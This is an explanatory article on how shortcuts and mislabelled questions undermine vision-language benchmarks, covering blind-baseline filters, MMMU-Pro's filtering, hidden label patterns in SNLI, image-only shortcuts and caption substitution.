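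Feng and colleagues compare a blind baseline to a test of one hypothesis about how a model might cheat. If the baseline fails, that hypothesis is probably wrong, but nobody can list all the other ways it might cheat. One of their examples is SWAG, whose filtering classifiers failed on questions that BERT later answered easily.

### How MMMU-Pro's filter aged

MMMU-Pro illustrates this problem in a benchmark with images. Its predecessor, MMMU, has about 11,500 questions, usually with four options. One asks which groups most strongly supported the Grange, "represented by the standing figure in the cartoon". Llama 3, a text-only model, identified the Grange as a farmers' organisation from its name and correctly chose Western farmers.

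To remove such questions, *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested four open text-only models on MMMU, ten times each. The models had to answer even when they responded that they needed the image. The researchers counted a question as answerable for a model if the model got it right more than five times, and deleted questions that were answerable for at least three models.

The filter would rarely have deleted a question because of luck. If the models made a new guess each time, a four-option question would be deleted about once in 33,000 cases. Even if each model always repeated its first guess, this would happen only 5% of the time. But the filter could keep questions that some models answered through shortcuts. A question stayed in the pool if two models answered it correctly all ten times and the other two did not.

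Yue and colleagues then sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions and increased the options from four to as many as ten. GPT-4o wrote the new options, Claude 3.5 screened them, and people reviewed them twice. The reviewers also removed 70 questions that had no clear connection to their images, which left 1,730.

The extra options lowered the chance rate from 24.9% to 12.8% and GPT-4o's score with images from 64.7% to 54.0%. If GPT-4o guessed whenever it didn't have the answer, fewer lucky guesses would explain 5.7 points of the 10.7-point drop in its score. The other 5 points suggest that the new wrong options were also harder to reject.

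The researchers also made a second version of every question as a screenshot or photo that includes the question and its options. A standard blind run is impossible in this format, because withholding the image also withholds the question. Text shortcuts remain, though, since a model that can read the image has the same words. GPT-4o could transcribe the text with about 92% accuracy.

In 2026, Asadi and colleagues ran three newer models on the 1,730 questions without the images. They describe the questions as having four options. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly and the share it must have answered by some means other than random guessing. The last column gives that share if the questions actually had up to ten options.

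| Model | Correct without images | Blind score | Beyond guessing, four options | Beyond guessing, ten options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 829 | 47.9% | 31% | 40% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 858 | 49.6% | 33% | 42% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 772 | 44.6% | 26% | 36% |

The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the ten-option and screenshot versions, and Yue and colleagues report four-option results only for comparison. If Asadi and colleagues used four options, their result is evidence about the text-only filter but not about the official benchmark.

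With four options per question, lucky guesses would account for about 290 to 320 of each model's correct answers, leaving between 454 and 569 unexplained. Models could probably already answer some of these questions in 2024, because the filter kept questions that two of its four models could reliably answer.

The newer models may also know more, and they reasoned at length before answering. *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on nine benchmarks and found that the share of accuracy that depended on the image fell slightly with model size, from 73 to 74% for the smallest models to 68 to 70% for the largest. However, stronger models don't always have higher blind scores. Gemini-3-Pro was the best of the three models on MMMU-Pro with images and the worst without them.

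Contamination is another possible cause, because MMMU-Pro has been public since September 2024. Asadi and colleagues argue that public benchmarks inevitably end up in training data, but they did not measure how much this affected MMMU-Pro.

The prompts differed as well. Asadi and colleagues used a prompt that implied an image was present, and GPT-5.1 scored lower on MMMU-Pro when they told it to guess. Part of the apparent ageing may therefore come from the change of prompt. Running the 2024 models with the 2026 prompt, and the newer models with the 2024 prompt, would show how large this part is. Measuring contamination would require new questions of the same kind, written after the models' training ended.

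### Questions with wrong or ambiguous answers

A wrong reference answer can let a question survive a blind filter. Suppose a question asks how many legs the spider in a photo has, and the reference answer is mistakenly 6. The blind twin answers 8 from general knowledge, the scoring program marks this as wrong, and the question survives. A full model that counts eight legs in the photo is also marked wrong, because neither the text nor the image leads to the reference answer.

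Blind filtering tends to increase the share of mislabelled questions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 four-option questions have wrong reference answers, and the text reveals the true answer to half of all questions, whether or not the label is correct. If the blind twin finds all these answers and guesses on the rest, about 400 questions survive the blind-only rule. About 44 of them are mislabelled, so the mislabelled share rises from 5% to 11%.

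*DatBench* provides some evidence of how common such defects are. It examined the questions that all its models got wrong with the images and removed any that GPT-5.2 judged ambiguous, mislabelled or unanswerable at the available image resolution.

| Benchmark | Questions | All models wrong | Removed after the check | Share of benchmark removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 2,500 | 57 | 36 | 1.4% |
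| AI2D | 3,088 | 342 | 131 | 4.2% |
| ChartQAPro | 1,948 | 693 | 335 | 17.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 855 | 420 | 24.3% |
| MME-RealWorld, driving scenes | 5,004 | 2,560 | 2,198 | 43.9% |

In MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.2 classified 331 questions as ambiguous, 256 as mislabelled and 74 as too low in resolution, with some questions in more than one group. By this classification, about half of the questions that every model got wrong were defective. In the driving scenes, the figure was 86%.

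These percentages describe questions that models failed with the images, not questions that survived a blind filter. But a model that fails a question with its image will probably fail it without the image too, so most of these questions would survive. Filtering MMMU-Pro with Gemini-2.5-Pro's blind answers would leave 872 questions. If the model answered the 420 suspect questions correctly only at the four-option chance rate of 25%, about 315 of them would survive, making up 36% of the remaining questions.

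The audit seems to have been too strict on MMMU-Pro. Gemini-3-Pro scored 81.0% with images in the tests by Asadi and colleagues, or about 1,401 correct answers. If it could only guess among four options on the 420 suspect questions, it would have had to answer 99% of the others correctly to reach that score. More likely, some of the suspect questions were sound but too hard for the models tested in *DatBench*, none of which had more than about 10 billion parameters. *DatBench* acknowledges that GPT-5.2 may have mistaken specialised but valid reasoning for a defect.

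The audit also missed some defects because it covered only questions that every model failed. If a yes/no question had the wrong reference answer, a single model that misread the image would have matched that answer and kept the question out of the audit.

### A label hidden in two halves

A model may not need to understand the image even when the text contains no clue and the reference answer is correct. Feng and colleagues showed this with artificial versions of SNLI, whose labels are entailment, neutral and contradiction.

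The simpler version has three copies of every item, one for each label, with the premise replaced by the label itself. A hypothesis-only model gets the same sentence with three different labels, so its accuracy can't exceed one in three. A full model can score 100% by using the label in the premise. But a premise-only model could do the same, so running both partial-input baselines would expose the problem.

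The second version hides the label from both baselines. Feng and colleagues added one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and another to the hypothesis (B, D or F). The table shows the label for each combination.

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
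| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. If all nine pairs are equally common, a model given only the A in the premise or only the B in the hypothesis can't predict the label better than chance, because each code word alone provides 0 bits of information about it. The pair provides log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so a model given both can determine the label.

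The original sentences still contain SNLI's old word patterns, which a hypothesis-only model could use. Feng and colleagues therefore also describe an extreme version that contains only the nine pairs. Neither partial-input model can beat chance on it, but the full model can score 100% without using any sentences.

A similar pattern could link images and questions. Imagine a benchmark that asks whether there is a dog in a photo. Half of the photos come from a website that adds its logo in one corner, and the questions use two different wordings. By accident, the correct answers follow this pattern:

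| | "Is there a dog?" | "Can you see a dog?" |
|---|---|---|
| Photo with logo | Yes | No |
| Photo without logo | No | Yes |

If the four combinations are equally common, a model that has only the question scores 50%, and so does a model that looks only for the logo. A model that uses both can score 100% without recognising a dog. If a blind twin guessed at random, the blind-only rule would delete about half the questions, but a model using the pattern would still answer all the rest correctly.

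The usual checks would not reveal the problem either. The visual gain would be 50 points, and shuffling the photos would cut the model's score to about 50%, the same results as if the model detected dogs. To expose its reliance on the logo, an evaluator would have to add or remove the dog while leaving the logo in place.

### One noun from the premise

Such a perfect pattern is unlikely to occur by accident, so Feng and colleagues also looked for weaker ones in the real SNLI data. They trained one BERT-based classifier on the hypotheses alone and another on each hypothesis plus the last noun of its premise.

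| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | 70.10% |
| Hypothesis and last noun of the premise | 74.6% |
| Hypothesis and full premise | 88.28% |

The hypothesis-only model failed 29.9% of the items, the ones a blind-only filter would keep. The extra noun raised accuracy by 4.5 points, so Feng and colleagues conclude that the second model solved 15% (4.5/29.9) of these "hard" items. The true share is higher if the second model also missed some items that the first had answered correctly, because the 4.5 points are a net gain.

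In one of these items, a boy hangs on a pole and smiles at the camera, and the hypothesis is that he is crying. The hypothesis-only model predicted "entailment". When the word "camera" from the premise was added to its input, the model correctly predicted "contradiction". To see what the model had learned, the researchers looked up the training items it represented most similarly to this one. With "camera" included, these were other contradictions about crying children, two of which had premises about a child smiling at a camera.

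Feng and colleagues call this an artefact because a person would not think that the word "camera" contradicts the hypothesis. Their other example is less clear. The hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys, and the extra noun is "train", from a premise about a toy train. That noun is weak but real evidence for the hypothesis, so some of the 4.5 points may come from reasonable use of a very incomplete premise.

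The last noun of the premise alone provided a quarter of the 18.2 points that the full premise added, even though the model could not have understood the premise from that noun. Similarly, a model with access to a photo could recognise one object and guess the rest. A blind filter would keep the questions the model answers this way, and its correct answers would count as visual gain.

### Answering from the image without the question

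A model can also use the image while ignoring the question. *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2026) looks for such cases in 23 benchmarks, using the majority vote of three open models. In the study, either the image or the question was replaced with one from another item, but the original answer options were kept. The table shows accuracy on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Correct image and question | Wrong image | Wrong question | Both wrong |
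|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | 77% | 61% | 30% | 26% |
| MMMU | 45% | 38% | 31% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro | 25% | 16% | 18% | 14% |
| MMStar | 50% | 23% | 34% | 24% |
| MMBench | 84% | 37% | 72% | 31% |
| POPE | 90% | 56% | 50% | 50% |

MMStar passes the usual test, because the models did no better with the right question and the wrong image than with both wrong. But with the right image and the wrong question, they scored 10 points higher. On MMBench, a general test of visual abilities, the difference was 41 points. The models could get most of the answers right by choosing the option that best matched the image.

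Frontier models can do this too. In one example, the researchers asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the temperature of the air on a cold, rainy day, with the options "salty", "sour", "sweet" and "none". Both models chose "sour" because it fitted the image, and both reported at least 95% confidence. One of them also wrote that the temperature question was a distraction.

Madaan and colleagues conclude that efforts to remove text shortcuts have inadvertently strengthened image shortcuts. Their results for MMMU and MMMU-Pro do not clearly support this. The advantage from having the right question fell from 11 points on MMMU to 2 on MMMU-Pro, as the designers intended, but the advantage from having the right image was 4 points on both.

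Blind filtering can increase the share of questions with image shortcuts. If a model can answer 40 of 100 questions from the text alone, 30 from the image alone and 30 only from both, removing the first 40 raises the share of image-only questions from 30% to 50%.

The Polish benchmark in *Jako Tako or Fluent?* is stronger evidence that shortcuts for answering without the image can survive careful checking. Its designers tested questions without images and multiple-choice items without the question, then revised those that models answered too easily. The table shows how the best model, Qwen3.5-397B in its reasoning mode, performed on the finished benchmark.

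| Question type | Full input | Without image | Without question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 65.9% | 29.1% | 56.0% |
| Yes/no | 83.9% | 54.2% | 51.5% |
| Open-ended | 64.5% | 12.1% | 0.0% |

On multiple-choice items, the model kept 85% of its accuracy without the question. Random guessing would have scored only 0.4% under the benchmark's circular evaluation, so luck can't explain this. The paper suggests that some wrong options did not fit the image. On open-ended items, where the model had no options to compare with the image, its accuracy fell to zero.

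Despite these results, the models may still use the question when they have the right one. A model given an irrelevant question and told to choose an option may reasonably pick the one that fits the image, and doing so takes some visual ability. An image shortcut is therefore less of a problem in a test of object recognition than in a test of whether a model can find the detail a question asks about.

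### Images that a caption can replace

A question may require someone to look at the image without requiring the answering model to do so. Fu and colleagues tested this by replacing each image with a short caption written by another model, InternVL3-14B. In roughly a third of model-benchmark pairs, the model did at least as well with the caption as with the image.

CountBench asks how many objects of a certain kind are in a photo. The eight models averaged 78.6% with the images and 9.5% without them, so most of its questions would survive a blind filter. But the captions recovered nearly all of the accuracy. If a caption mentions six headsets, the answering model only has to read the number.

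The captions worked less well on CLEVR, a set of questions about arrangements of simple shapes. In one scene, a small yellow cube is partly hidden behind another object. The caption described the cube as apparently cylindrical or rounded, so a model that relied on the caption answered "cylinder".

A question can require vision even when the caption test gives a good result. InternVL3-14B, for example, had to see the headsets before it could count them. A poor result may only mean that the caption left out or misdescribed the relevant object, as it did with the yellow cube, so it doesn't prove that the question requires complex visual reasoning.
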